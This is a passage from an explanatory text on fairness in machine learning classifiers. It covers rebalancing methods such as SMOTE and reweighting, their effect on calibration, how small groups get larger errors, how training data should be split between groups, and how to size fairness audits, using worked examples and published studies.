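Ma and colleagues' Theorem 1 turns this comparison into a general bound. Let b be group B's share of all positives, which is 9 per cent in the example. Under the theorem's conditions, topping up shrinks the equal opportunity gap by at least

κ × c ÷ (b × (1 − b)) × log(1 + (OR − 1) × (b + κ))

The original gap must be at least as large as the reduction, so this is also a lower bound on the gap itself. The constants κ and c come from the conditions, which concern the files just below the acceptance threshold:

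- Group B must be over-represented there. For every file whose log-odds are between −log(OR) and 0, group B's share of the positives must exceed b by at least κ.
- Enough positives must be there. Among all positives, the density of the log-odds just below zero must be at least c.
- Group A must still have a true positive rate at least as high as group B's after topping up.

With an odds ratio of 4, the first condition covers files with a chance of success between 20 and 50 per cent. The original example has no such files, so c is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee, even though the gap is 16 percentage points. The whole gap comes from the mix of files, which topping up with extra positives does not change. The bound therefore covers only the part of a gap that topping up could remove.

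The variant has only one kind of file in the range, which is too few to meet the density condition, but an earlier step of the proof applies to it exactly. That step multiplies the share of all positives who are newly accepted (60 of 4,400) by κ ÷ (b × (1 − b)), which is 11 here. The result is 15 points, which matches the gap's fall from 16 points to 1.

Ma and colleagues conclude that the difference in base rates creates an equal opportunity gap, but their proof supports a narrower claim because it depends on the condition on κ. A low base rate harms a group through this mechanism only when the group's positives are concentrated just below the threshold. If group A's positives were over-represented there instead, topping up would correct errors for a larger share of A+ than of B+ and widen the gap. For a classifier trained on a finite sample, the theorem also subtracts an allowance for estimation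 error and for a model that cannot match the true probabilities.

### Rebalancing in practice

Practitioners cannot draw extra B+ cases from the ideal distribution, so they use substitutes. Reweighting makes each existing case count more, and oversampling repeats cases at random. SMOTE creates a synthetic case at a random point on the line between an existing case and one of its nearest neighbours. ADASYN works similarly but creates more synthetic cases where the other class is common. *From Medical Records to AI-Ready Datasets*, a guide for clinical researchers, warns that none of these methods creates new independent information.

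Ma and colleagues tested several of them with simulated data in which every case has 15 features. In one series, each group had 3,000 training cases, and half of group A's were positive. They reduced group B's positives from 1,500 to 30, adding negatives to keep the group's size constant, and trained a logistic regression each time. The equal opportunity gap first grew, then shrank when group B had very few positives. The smaller gap was not an improvement, because by then the classifier was rejecting more of the positives in both groups.

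Their main comparison used 2,000 cases in A+, 3,000 in A−, 1,000 in B+ and 3,000 in B−, with results averaged over 200 runs. Full balancing brings all four cells up to the size of the largest. They also proposed an adaptive method, ACASA, which starts with no extra cases and tries adding or removing them in one cell at a time. It tests each option on real cases held back from training, discards any that lowers accuracy by more than a set amount, and keeps the one with the smallest gap. It stops when no option improves the gap enough.

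| Training data | Equal opportunity gap | Accuracy with four equal cells |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 28.0 points | 61.9% |
| Full balancing by reweighting | 23.6 points | 73.5% |
| Full balancing with SMOTE | 21.4 points | 75.6% |
| Full balancing with ADASYN | 20.6 points | 75.8% |
| Adaptive reweighting | 16.7 points | 73.1% |
| Adaptive SMOTE | 14.5 points | 75.3% |
| Adaptive ADASYN | 15.3 points | 75.2% |

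The measured gains in accuracy are too high because the test data, with 5,000 cases in every cell, resembled the balanced training data more than the original population. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier trained on unchanged data may be more accurate in the original population.

The simulation also favours rebalancing because a high value of the fourth feature suggests a positive outcome in group A but a negative one in group B. The feature averages 0.4 among group A's positives and −1.2 among its negatives, compared with −0.8 and 1.6 in group B. Logistic regression without the group label has to give the feature a single weight, and rebalancing shifts that weight towards the value that fits group B. *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (2026), a study of a heart failure algorithm, also simulated features that had the same relation to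 the outcome in both groups, and in that case every method of adding data only added noise. The features in the running example also have the same relation to the outcome in both groups, and even full balancing, which would add 3,600 cases to B+ and 2,400 to B−, changes none of its decisions.

Ma and colleagues also used the COMPAS records, with men as group A and women as group B, to predict reoffending within two years from age, criminal history and type of charge. Over 100 random splits of the data, full balancing reduced the gap and the adaptive method reduced it further, mostly in its first step. The adaptive method could lose up to 2.5 percentage points of accuracy in cross-validation. But a positive here is a person who reoffends, so raising women's true positive rate means labeling more of the women who reoffend as high-risk, which does not benefit them.

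### Twenty more examples

Wang and colleagues studied a real B+ cell, the top-scoring answers that pupils still learning English gave in California's eighth-grade science test. These answers made up under 1 per cent of all responses. The researchers further trained BERT, a language model, to reproduce human marks of 0, 1 or 2. For each of five questions they used a small training sample, which by their figures would have held roughly 5 to 26 top-scoring answers from English learners.

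The classifier gave top marks to other pupils more often than to English learners, and the gap was larger than in the human marks. The next table shows by how many percentage points, averaged over ten runs, and what happened when the researchers added 20 top-scoring answers from English learners.

| Added to the training data | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Question 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
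| Nothing | 0.97 | 1.32 | 0.73 | 1.56 | 1.35 |
| 20 real answers | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 1.70 | 1.31 |
| 20 duplicates | 1.07 | 1.21 | 0.36 | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| 20 paraphrases | 0.82 | 1.32 | 0.75 | 2.23 | 1.42 |
| 20 synthetic answers | −0.14 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 1.70 | 0.50 |

The language model GPT-4o made the synthetic answers by combining the content of other pupils' top-scoring answers with the phrasing of English learners. Unlike duplicating or paraphrasing, this adds information from outside the scarce examples, and on average it worked best. But it assumes that content and phrasing can be separated, and each synthetic answer received the top mark automatically. The results also varied a good deal between runs, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.3 points.

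Wang and colleagues attribute the widened difference to scarce data, but the widening alone does not prove this. In the running example, even the best possible rule turns a 30-point difference in base rates into a 40-point difference in acceptances. Better evidence is that adding the real answers clearly reduced the excess on three questions, though it slightly increased it on the fourth and had almost no effect on the fifth.

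### The cost to calibration

Medical researchers have tested rebalancing for years, but they usually balance outcomes without regard to groups. They count the disease or death they want to predict as the positive outcome. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) predicted whether ovarian tumours were malignant in 3,369 women, 20 per cent of whom had a malignancy. They trained logistic regressions on the original data and on data balanced by undersampling (discarding benign cases), oversampling or SMOTE.

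The models trained on the original data and on balanced data ranked patients about equally well, with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.80. But balancing 518 malignant tumours against 2,177 benign ones multiplies the odds of malignancy in the training data by 4.2, and the models trained on balanced data overestimated the odds by a factor of about 3.7 to 4.5. At a threshold of 50 per cent, the model trained on the original data found 31 per cent of the malignancies, while those trained on balanced data found around 70 per cent. Lowering the original-data model's threshold to 19 per cent gave similar results without distorting the probabilities.

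*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to more complex models and ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. None of the three methods improved ranking overall, and all of them made the probabilities less accurate. When TabPFN, a foundation model for tables, predicted raised ketone levels in people with diabetes, its AUC was 0.78 on the original data and between 0.75 and 0.78 after rebalancing, while its mean squared error rose from 0.140 to between 0.158 and 0.193. The one clear gain in ranking came from a random forest predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, where undersampling raised the AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 but also increased the mean squared error sevenfold.

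Extreme weights can make a score meaningless as a probability. The review *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* describes a model that gave people who died by suicide a weight of 124/125 and everyone else a weight of 1/125. Those weights multiply the odds by 124, so a person with a true risk of 1 per cent would score about 56 per cent.

These findings are compatible with the improvements that Ma and colleagues report. The medical studies tested their models on data with the original proportions of outcomes and did not compare true positive rates between groups. Unlike lowering everyone's threshold, adding positive examples only from group B raises scores most for files typical of B's positives. As a result, a given score can imply a lower chance of success in group B than in group A.

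If the organisers want accurate probabilities, they can recalibrate the scores after rebalancing. In the variant, however, this returns the scores of applicants with references to 40 per cent, and they lose the places they gained through inflated scores unless the organisers lower the threshold. Rebalancing does more than change the effective threshold when it helps an inflexible model rank people better, or when the added cases contain new information.

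### Comments that mention an identity

The scarce examples can also be negatives. Classifiers that moderate online discussions usually treat toxic comments as positives. The rare cell is then B−, which contains non-toxic comments that mention an identity, such as a religion or a sexual orientation. Suppose a word for such an identity occurs in 300 training comments and 240 of them are toxic. A model can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity and flag a friendly comment that contains it.

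*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) used comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to show that imbalances in the training data could bias a classifier's treatment of common identity terms. It measured this bias partly with artificial test comments. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) added a large test set of real comments and measures that do not depend on one threshold. These measures can show, for example, that a classifier ranks comments correctly within each identity but gives higher scores to all the comments about one identity.

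Adding friendly comments can improve or harm calibration, depending on why they were scarce. Ma and colleagues distinguish sampling imbalance, where the training data misrepresent the cases a classifier will be used on, from population imbalance, where the groups really differ. If most comments that mention a religion are friendly but the training set contains mainly abusive ones, adding friendly comments in the right proportion makes the scores more accurate. Group B's low base rate is a population imbalance, so adding positive examples from that group makes the scores less accurate.

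## What happens when one group is a small part of the training data

In the worked example, only a fifth of the applicants belong to group B. Moritz Hardt called this problem sample size disparity in *How big data is unfair*, and argued that it makes models less accurate for minorities even if the data are free of bias. His argument has three premises:

- A classifier makes fewer errors when it has more training data.
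- A minority supplies less data than the majority.
- The recorded facts relate to the outcome differently in the two groups.

The argument depends on the groups being different. If the same facts predict the same outcomes in both, the majority's data are as useful as the minority's own for predicting the minority's outcomes. Suppose the organisers of the course use 500 past applicants to estimate the chance that someone with a strong file succeeds. About 260 would have strong files, but only 20 of those would come from group B. The estimate from all 260 has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, compared with 9 points for an estimate from group B alone. A separate model for group B would therefore make its predictions less accurate.

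Hardt stated this condition when he assumed that a classifier learned on the general population does not transfer faithfully to the minority. He noted that extra data may help both groups if they form one homogeneous population. A larger group does not necessarily get more accurate decisions, although Hardt expected majorities to. In the worked example, the best rule is more accurate for group B, the smaller group.

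### Features that mean different things

Hardt's example is a social network that tries to tell real user names from fake ones. Many white Americans share the same names, so a very rare name in that group suggests a fake profile. In some ethnic groups, names are far more varied, and a real person may have a name that nobody else on the network has. A classifier trained mainly on white Americans would treat many real names from these groups as fake.

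The overall error rate can hide a much higher error rate for a small group. An overall error of 5 per cent might reflect uncertainty that no classifier could remove. It might also mean, as Hardt pointed out, that the classifier is wrong about half of the ethnic names and right about all the rest. That would happen if ethnic names made up a tenth of the total.

Morgenstern and Roth give an extreme example of this, in which two thirds of people belong to the majority and there is only one feature. In the majority, everyone who has the feature succeeds and everyone without it fails, while the reverse is true in the minority. With 300 people, the numbers are as follows.

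| | Majority (200 people) | Minority (100 people) | Chance of success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 100, all succeed | 50, all fail | 67% |
| Feature absent | 100, all fail | 50, all succeed | 33% |

The best rule that ignores group membership accepts people with the feature. It classifies everyone in the majority correctly and everyone in the minority incorrectly, so its overall error is 33 per cent. A rule that used the group label would make no mistakes. Half of each group succeeds, so unequal base rates cannot explain the difference in error between the groups.

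A larger sample would not help either, since the proportions in the table would stay the same. Even equal numbers from each group would not produce a good rule, because the feature would then predict nothing in the combined data and any rule that ignored group membership would be wrong half the time. The minority needs a rule that uses group membership, or another feature that has the same relationship to the outcome in both groups.

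Hardt considered training a separate classifier for each group but saw several obstacles. The designer would have to record and use a protected attribute, which some people find objectionable in itself, and minority groups overlap and have unclear boundaries. He also noted that no efficient algorithm was known for learning an arbitrary combination of two linear classifiers. That limit concerns the worst case, and flexible models such as random forests can often fit different patterns for different groups if they have enough examples and some way to tell the groups apart.

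### Giving the smaller group more weight

A more realistic example from Morgenstern and Roth is university admissions. Well-funded suburban schools in the United States offer many Advanced Placement (AP) science courses, which are taught at university level, so taking them is a sign of talent. Poorly funded city schools offer few or none, so talented and ordinary students alike don't take them. Talent may be equally common in both kinds of school, but a single model will mostly fit the suburban majority and penalise students who have not taken the courses.

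Suppose 800 suburban and 200 city students apply to university, and 60 per cent of each group would succeed there. Of the suburban students, 600 took AP courses and 440 of these would succeed, while 40 of the other 200 would. None of the city students could take AP courses. Of the 400 applicants without AP courses, 160, or 40 per cent, would succeed. The most accurate rule that ignores the type of school therefore rejects all 400, including the 120 city students who would succeed.

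If each city student counts four times, the two groups have equal weight. The chance of success without AP courses then appears to be 52 per cent, so the rule now accepts everyone.

| Rule | Capable city students accepted | Mistakes about suburban students | Mistakes about city students | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores school, actual group sizes | 0% | 200 | 120 | 320 |
| Ignores school, equal group weights | 100% | 320 | 80 | 400 |
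| Uses type of school | 100% | 200 | 80 | 280 |

Weighting the two groups equally helps the city students but increases total mistakes. Including the type of school as an input helps the city students just as much without adding mistakes about suburban students.

Ma and colleagues work out when such a change in weight raises a score. Without the group label, the score for a file is an average of the two groups' chances of success, weighted by how many people with that file come from each group. Giving group B more weight moves the average towards B's chance. If w is group B's share of the data, the log-odds of success for file x change with w at the rate

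g_A(x) × g_B(x) × (η_B(x) − η_A(x)) ÷ (q(x, 0) × q(x, 1))

Here g is how common the file is within a group, and η is the chance that a group member with that file succeeds. The term q(x, 1) is the share of all cases that have the file and succeed, and q(x, 0) is the share that have it and fail. Everything except the difference between η_B and η_A is positive or zero, so the score rises only if B's members succeed more often than A's members with the same file.

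In the worked example, η_B and η_A are equal for every file, so giving group B more weight changes no scores and leaves the gap in true positive rates unchanged. It also does not help the applicants with references from the evening school. Nobody in group A has such a reference, so g_A is zero and these applicants' score stays at 40 per cent, whereas adding only successful members of group B had raised it to 73 per cent.

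Giving group B more weight can also harm it. In the earlier counterexample, people with strong files succeed less often in group B than in group A, so equal group weights would lower the score for a strong file from 78 to 71 per cent. If the organisers required a 75 per cent chance of success, they would then reject every strong file, including those of the 360 qualified members of group B whom they had accepted before.

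Ma and colleagues' Theorem 2 turns this into a lower bound on the equal opportunity gap. It compares the real population with one in which the groups are equally large but otherwise unchanged. Under its conditions, equalising the sizes shrinks the gap by at least

κ × c × c′ ÷ (b × (1 − b)) × (group A's share of the data − ½)

Here b, κ and c play the same roles as in their theorem on base rates. The new constant, c′, is a minimum rate at which the log-odds of files just below the threshold rise as group B's share grows. It must be positive, so members of B with those files must succeed more often than members of A with the same files. Scores just above the threshold must not fall.

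Ma and colleagues write that unequal group sizes alone create a gap, but this is true only under these conditions. They acknowledge that a low base rate in group B makes the conditions less likely to hold, because it tends to make B's members less likely to succeed than A's members with the same file. A group that is both small and has a low base rate may therefore gain nothing from extra weight.

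They also simulated 6,000 training cases with equal base rates, reducing group B from 3,000 cases to 60. As the group shrank, the equal opportunity gap generally grew, while accuracy changed comparatively little. Balancing the cells with synthetic cases from SMOTE or ADASYN reduced the gap substantially, but the results became unstable when group B was smallest. Reweighting generally reduced the gap less. As in their other simulations, one feature had opposite meanings in the two groups, so the results show what happens when groups differ in the way the argument requires.

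### Separating bias, variance and noise

Hardt saw no principled way to tell whether errors came from noise or from a poor model. Chen, Johansson and Sontag made an early attempt to separate the causes in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018). They imagine training the same algorithm on many random samples and split each group's expected error into three parts.

| Part of the error | Source | Example | Remedy |
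|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | The available facts do not determine the outcome | Capable applicants with weak files | Record more facts |
| Bias | The model's typical prediction differs from the best one | The feature with opposite meanings | Use a more flexible model |
| Variance | Predictions change with the particular sample | Seven past applicants with a reference | Collect more cases |

The gap between two groups is then

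gap = |difference in noise + difference in bias + difference in variance|

For yes-or-no predictions, variance can also reduce the error, because when the typical prediction is wrong, a chance departure from it is correct. The split applies to false negative and false positive rates as well as to overall error.

More data of the same kind mainly reduces variance. In the worked example, the best rule has no bias or variance, so the gap comes entirely from noise and adding applicants would not close it. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, a model can equalise the groups' errors only by adding bias or variance or by using more information. More information can also make predictions more accurate, so they recommend improving the data before constraining the model.

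One study used census records of 32,561 people and a random forest to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The model did not use gender. It missed 39 per cent of the men and 45 per cent of the women who earned that much, and wrongly predicted a high income for 11 per cent of the other men and 3 per cent of the other women. When the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap between men's and women's false negative rates shrank by 40 per cent.

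Chen and colleagues fitted curves to the results to estimate the gaps that would remain with unlimited data. They estimated a gap of 4 points in false negative rates and 8 points in false positive rates. By these estimates, more data would reduce the false negative gap by about a third from its level in the full data and would hardly change the false positive gap. The false negative estimate is uncertain because the women's rate alone had a margin of error of more than 6 points.

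The noise was harder to measure. One method put the lowest achievable error for men between 10 and 19 per cent, while another put it between 0.1 and 4 per cent. The occupation data were of more practical use. Among people in executive or managerial jobs, the model missed 41 per cent of the high-earning women but only 16 per cent of the high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggested that finer job categories might help.

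Their study of intensive care shows that a group's size can be a poor guide to its error rate. They predicted deaths from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients, 71 per cent of whom were white. The error rate was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up only 3 per cent, and highest for patients in the "Other" category. Error rates for Black and Hispanic patients were very different, although the two groups died at similar rates, 10.9 and 10.3 per cent. More training data narrowed some of the gaps between groups.

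In a third test, the researchers predicted ratings from the text of book reviews. The mean squared error was 0.36 for books by women and 0.22 for books by men. Their fitted curves suggested that more reviews of books by the less represented gender might remove the gap completely. When they trained a separate model for each group in preliminary tests, however, errors rose in both groups because each model had fewer examples to learn from.

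### How much data to collect from each group

Chen and colleagues' curves did not allow one group's data to improve predictions about another. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, added this effect. In their scaling model, the expected error for group g is

σ² ÷ n_g^p + τ² ÷ n^q + δ

Here n_g is the number of examples from the group and n is the total number. The constants σ and τ measure how much the error depends on n_g and n respectively, and δ is the error that remains with unlimited data. All three can differ between groups. The exponents p and q determine how quickly the error falls as n_g and n grow. If each group has its own model, only n_g matters, so τ is zero. If group membership is irrelevant to the prediction and the model correctly reflects this, only n matters, so σ is zero. The third premise of Hardt's argument is therefore a claim that σ is above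 zero.

When it is, the share of each group that minimises the overall error is proportional to

(population share × σ²)^(1 ÷ (p + 1))

If p is 1 and σ is the same for groups A and B, which make up 80 and 20 per cent of the population, the best training set takes a third of its examples from group B. The next table shows the part of the error that depends on how the examples are divided between the groups, in units of σ² ÷ n.

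| Share of examples from group B | Group A | Group B | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 5 | 2 |
| 33% | 1.5 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first examples from a group reduce its error more than later ones, so maximizing overall accuracy requires taking more than a proportional share of examples from the smaller group. An equal split gives the same average error as a proportional one but removes the difference in error between the groups.

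Rolf and colleagues varied the groups' shares in five datasets while keeping the total number of examples fixed. At intermediate shares, the overall error barely changed, but the errors for individual groups could change considerably. Designers could therefore often improve accuracy for one group with little loss of overall accuracy. Giving more weight to a group's existing examples helped most when the group had very few, but it still helped less than a well-chosen training set did.

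How much a group's own data mattered depended on the task. In one, a model had to decide whether a picture showed something that moves by air or by land. The groups were animals (birds and horses) and vehicles (planes and cars). According to the fitted curves, almost all the improvement came from examples of the same group. For predicting income or who would complete an online course, the total number of examples mattered more.

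The fitted constants were too unstable to identify the best training mix reliably. Rolf and colleagues used 5,000 book reviews, half from each of two genres, to forecast the best mix for a new sample of 40,000. Over ten trials, the recommended share of one genre ranged from 0.002 to 82 per cent. On average, the recommended mixes still gave a lower error for the worse-off genre than equal or proportional shares did.

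More data can also make predictions worse. Rolf and colleagues removed one study at a time from a collection of skin images. Leaving out a study with few malignant lesions could improve predictions for studies with many, possibly because it changed the base rate in the training data.

### When balance matters

The standard advice is to balance the training data by collecting more examples from under-represented groups or giving the existing ones more weight. This has had some success. A 2018 audit found that commercial facial recognition systems were less accurate for certain groups. Rolf and colleagues report that companies then collected more data on those groups and often improved the systems' overall accuracy as well.

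Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tested the advice across many ways of dividing people and images into groups. They trained a model on a random part of a dataset, then trained it further on eleven versions of a second part. Each version had the same number of examples, but the share from one group ranged from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. They repeated each test nine times.

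The study used four datasets: coloured handwritten digits, chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. For each way of dividing the data into groups, the researchers fitted a straight line relating a group's share of the training data to the model's balanced accuracy for that group, which is the average of its accuracy on positives and on negatives. In the three real-world datasets, the slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means that balanced accuracy for a group rises by about 14 percentage points as its share grows from nothing to the whole training set.

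The next table shows some results from fine-tuning the whole network, averaged over the two groups in each pair.

| Task | Groups divided by | Gain as a group's share rises from 0 to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs in X-rays | Sex | 0.4 points |
| | Age | 0.9 points |
| | Direction of the X-ray | 3.4 points |
| Malignant skin lesions | Sex | 5.8 points |
| | Place on the body | 8.2 points |
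| | Source of the images | 12.9 points |
| Toxic comments | Mention of gender | 2.3 points |
| | Mention of race | 3.7 points |
| | Mention of sexual orientation | 9.4 points |

A model trained further only on X-rays of men was almost as accurate for women as one trained further only on X-rays of women. But the starting model had already been trained on data from both sexes, so this result does not show what happens when a group is missing from all the training data.

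Alloula and colleagues examined three common explanations for why some groups benefit more than others from a larger share of the training data: the group was under-represented in the initial data, the initial model was less accurate for it, or its numbers of positive and negative examples were very unequal. None of these consistently predicted the benefit across the datasets. For example, patients with medical support devices made up a minority of the initial X-rays but gained little from a larger share.

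The explanations held in some cases. In the comments data, the benefit correlated strongly with a group's initial accuracy (0.93) and with its balance of positives and negatives (−0.95). In the X-ray data, the correlation with initial accuracy was moderate (0.52). These results come from only 12 groups of comments and 22 groups of X-rays.

### Similar and separate representations

Alloula and colleagues propose a different explanation, the latent separation hypothesis. A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, called a latent representation, before it makes a prediction. If positives from both groups have similar representations, and so do negatives, the model should learn much the same thing from either group's examples. If the two groups' representations are far apart, the model needs examples from each group.

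In one experiment, a model classified handwritten digits, coloured red or green, as even or odd. Colour is irrelevant to this task, so a model trained further only on red digits also worked on green ones. But a model trained further only on low digits did badly on high ones, because training on 3s does not help much in recognising a 7 as odd. The representations of low and high digits were about twice as far apart as those of red and green ones. Base rates, initial accuracy and group sizes were the same for both ways of grouping the digits, so they could not explain the difference.

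In the real datasets, too, a group's own data tended to matter more when the representations were further apart. The correlation also held when the researchers trained the whole network or started from scratch, but ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. They found a similar pattern in two large radiology models that other researchers had trained on more than a million images each. Balancing X-rays by direction or imaging procedure raised the groups' average accuracy by 2 to 3 points, while balancing them by gender or race had little effect.

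They also prove part of the hypothesis. Suppose that, for positives and for negatives alike, the distributions of representations in the two groups differ by at most ε in total variation. This is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event. If two classifiers use the same representation, then for each group

change in the group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

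Accuracy here means balanced accuracy. If ε is small, changing the mix of groups cannot greatly affect one group's accuracy unless it also affects overall accuracy, which barely changed in the researchers' experiments on real data. But the theorem requires a fixed representation, as when only the last layer of the network is trained. The effects were much smaller in the experiments that trained only the last layer, and no average slope in the real datasets exceeded 0.02. When the researchers trained the whole network, the separation stayed roughly constant, but they did not prove that it must.

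The converse of the theorem does not always hold, because the groups' representations can be far apart without balance mattering, as the worked example shows. If we treat the file as the representation, the groups differ most among the negatives, where the shares with strong files are 19 points apart. So ε is 0.19, and the theorem would allow a group's accuracy to change by 38 points or more. Yet a classifier trained only on group A would learn the same rule as one trained only on group B, because each kind of file gives the same chance of success in both groups.

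Alloula and colleagues tested whether separation causes the sensitivity by training an X-ray model with a penalty for separating the groups. The distance between the groups' representations fell by about 13 per cent, and the average slope fell from 0.01 to zero. Overall accuracy also fell, from 79 to 74 per cent. This is weak evidence for a causal link, because the original slope was small and the penalty may have removed useful medical information along with the differences between groups.

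Measuring the separation before collecting data could still help designers decide which groups to balance. But the estimates need enough cases. In the skin data, where the smallest group had only 60 images, even randomly chosen groups appeared to be more than 0.25 apart. Alloula and colleagues also warn that others could misuse their findings to avoid investing in data on marginalised groups. Their experiments kept the total number of examples fixed, so every extra example from one group replaced one from the other. A slope of zero therefore means that examples from either group are equally useful, and the model might still improve with more of both.

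## Measuring a group's error rate from few positives

A shortage of positives affects testing as well as training. To measure a classifier's errors on a group, an auditor runs the classifier on cases from that group with recorded outcomes and counts the mistakes. The true positive rate depends only on the positives among those cases. If the group is small and has a low base rate, the auditor may have very few positives.

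### The margin of error

Suppose the course organisers test their classifier on a random sample of 1,000 applicants. About 800 belong to group A and 200 to group B, so the sample contains 400 positives from A but only 40 from B. The classifier accepts 384 of the 400 and 32 of the 40, which gives true positive rates of 96 per cent for A and 80 per cent for B.

The standard error, which measures how much such a rate varies from sample to sample, is

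√(TPR × (1 − TPR) ÷ number of positives)

Only 4 per cent of the sample counts towards group B's estimate, because that fraction is the group's share of the sample multiplied by its base rate. The standard error is 1.0 percentage point for group A and 6.3 points for group B.

The gap of 16 points between the groups has a standard error of 6.4 points, nearly all of it due to group B. The 95 per cent interval, about two standard errors either way, runs from 3 to 29 points. It excludes zero, so the gap is just detectable. However, a test of this size would detect a true gap of 16 points only about 70 per cent of the time. If group B's true rate were 88 per cent, making the gap 8 points, the test would miss it two times out of three. An audit that finds no significant gap may therefore have had too few positives to detect one.

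To measure group B's rate to within 3 points, the organisers would need about 680 of its positives. That means testing about 17,000 randomly chosen applicants.

### Sampling the smaller group on purpose

The organisers could instead recruit only members of group B. They would then need about 3,400 people, a fifth as many, because the group's small share of the applicants would no longer affect the number, though its low base rate still would.

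To compare two groups, an auditor has to divide the sample between them. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, show that the best split for comparing true positive rates gives each group a share proportional to

√(TPR × (1 − TPR) ÷ base rate)

This is 0.28 for group A and 0.89 for group B, so 76 per cent of the sample should come from group B. The next table shows how many applicants the organisers would need for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

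| True gap | Random sample | Best split between groups |
|---|---|---|
| 16 points | about 1,260 | about 420 |
| 8 points | about 3,360 | about 1,240 |

Singh and colleagues applied their formula to a model that predicts high incomes from US census data. Its true positive rate was 79 per cent for white people and 68 per cent for Black people. An audit would need 1,379 cases to detect this 11-point gap, compared with 855 to detect the 9-point gap in acceptance rates. Both figures assume the best split of the sample between the two groups. A random sample would have to be larger, because Black people made up only 7 per cent of the data. Comparing acceptance rates is also easier because it doesn't require knowing the true outcomes.

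If the outcomes are already on record, an auditor can select cases by outcome as well as by group. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) did this with chest X-rays in *meval*, a statistical toolbox for medical imaging. For each of 11 diagnostic labels, they drew 35 positives from each of five racial groups, or as many as were available. This guards against having almost no positives from a group, but with 35 positives, an estimated true positive rate of 80 per cent still has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. Random selection within each combination of group and outcome preserves the true and false positive rates but changes the base rates, so accuracy and positive predictive value no longer describe the original population unless the auditor reweights the cases.

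A larger sample reduces only random error. If the recorded outcomes are systematically wrong for one group, more data will make the estimate of that group's error rate more precise but won't remove the bias.

### What overall accuracy leaves out

The classifier in the worked example classifies 8,720 of the 10,000 applicants correctly, an overall accuracy of 87 per cent. Suppose the organisers replaced it with one that made the same decisions about group A but rejected everyone in group B. The replacement would reject 320 more people who would succeed and 80 more who would fail, so overall accuracy would fall only to 85 per cent.

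The overall true positive rate is not much better as a warning. If group B's rate fell from 80 per cent to zero, the overall rate would still be 87 per cent, down from 95, because group B supplies only 9 per cent of the positives.

### The largest gap among many small groups

Auditors often divide people by several characteristics at once, such as race, sex and age, and report the largest gap between any two groups. This figure tends to overstate the true gap. Suppose each group has 40 positives and a true rate of 80 per cent. Chance alone would produce an average gap of about 7 points between two groups, about 19 between the highest and lowest of ten groups, and about 27 between the highest and lowest of forty.

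Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same upward bias in all six summary measures they examined, including the largest difference, the largest ratio and the variance between groups. They propose using the variance because its bias has a simple form. On average,

observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error

Subtracting an estimate of the last term removes the bias. In the example with equal groups, the squared standard error accounts for all the observed variance, so the corrected figure is about zero.

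The usual bootstrap interval for such a figure also fails. The bootstrap draws many new samples from the observed cases, with replacement, and measures how much the result varies. Each new sample adds noise to the noise already in the data. Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people in 100 groups with equal accuracy. In 1,000 runs, the ordinary 95 per cent bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance of zero, even with the correction above. After a second correction for the added noise, more than 99 per cent of the intervals contained it. When accuracy differed between groups, the doubly corrected intervals contained the true variance in 93 to 95 per cent of runs.

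The correction changed the researchers' conclusions about a real dataset. They trained an income model on census records and compared five racial groups, eight age groups and the 40 combinations of the two. The smallest age group made up 0.1 per cent of the test data. The uncorrected intervals indicated that true positive rates differed between groups, but the corrected ones included zero, so the data were compatible with equal rates but did not prove them.

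Another common precaution is to leave out the smallest groups. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, studied a method that sets a different threshold for each group to reduce disparities. One test set, from the COMPAS records, included seven Asian defendants and one Native American. A rate measured on one person can only be 0 or 100 per cent. When Narla excluded groups of fewer than 30, the conclusions reversed. But Lum and colleagues warn that leaving out small groups may further marginalise already marginalised people.

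Some groups are too small for any test to show that they are at a disadvantage. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated this limit for acceptance rates in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. If a classifier rejects 90 per cent of the population, a group needs at least 35 members before even the rejection of all of them is statistically significant. At that rate, 35 people would all be rejected by chance 2.5 per cent of the time, and a smaller group more often. An auditor should report a group below this limit as untested, not as having passed.

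### How the measures respond to imbalance

With very few positives, a measure can take only a few values. Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, studied this by listing every possible result for 56 people. Each person belongs to one of two groups and is a true positive, false positive, true negative or false negative, which gives eight combinations. There are 553,270,671 ways to divide 56 people among these combinations, and the researchers treated them as equally likely.

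The equal opportunity gap was sensitive to the number of positives. If each group has one positive, the gap can only be −100, 0 or 100 points, and half the possible pairs of true positive rates give a gap of zero, or perfect fairness. With ten positives in each group, only one in eleven pairs does. If a group has no positives, the gap is undefined. Differences in acceptance rates and in accuracy were more consistent because they are calculated from everyone in a group.

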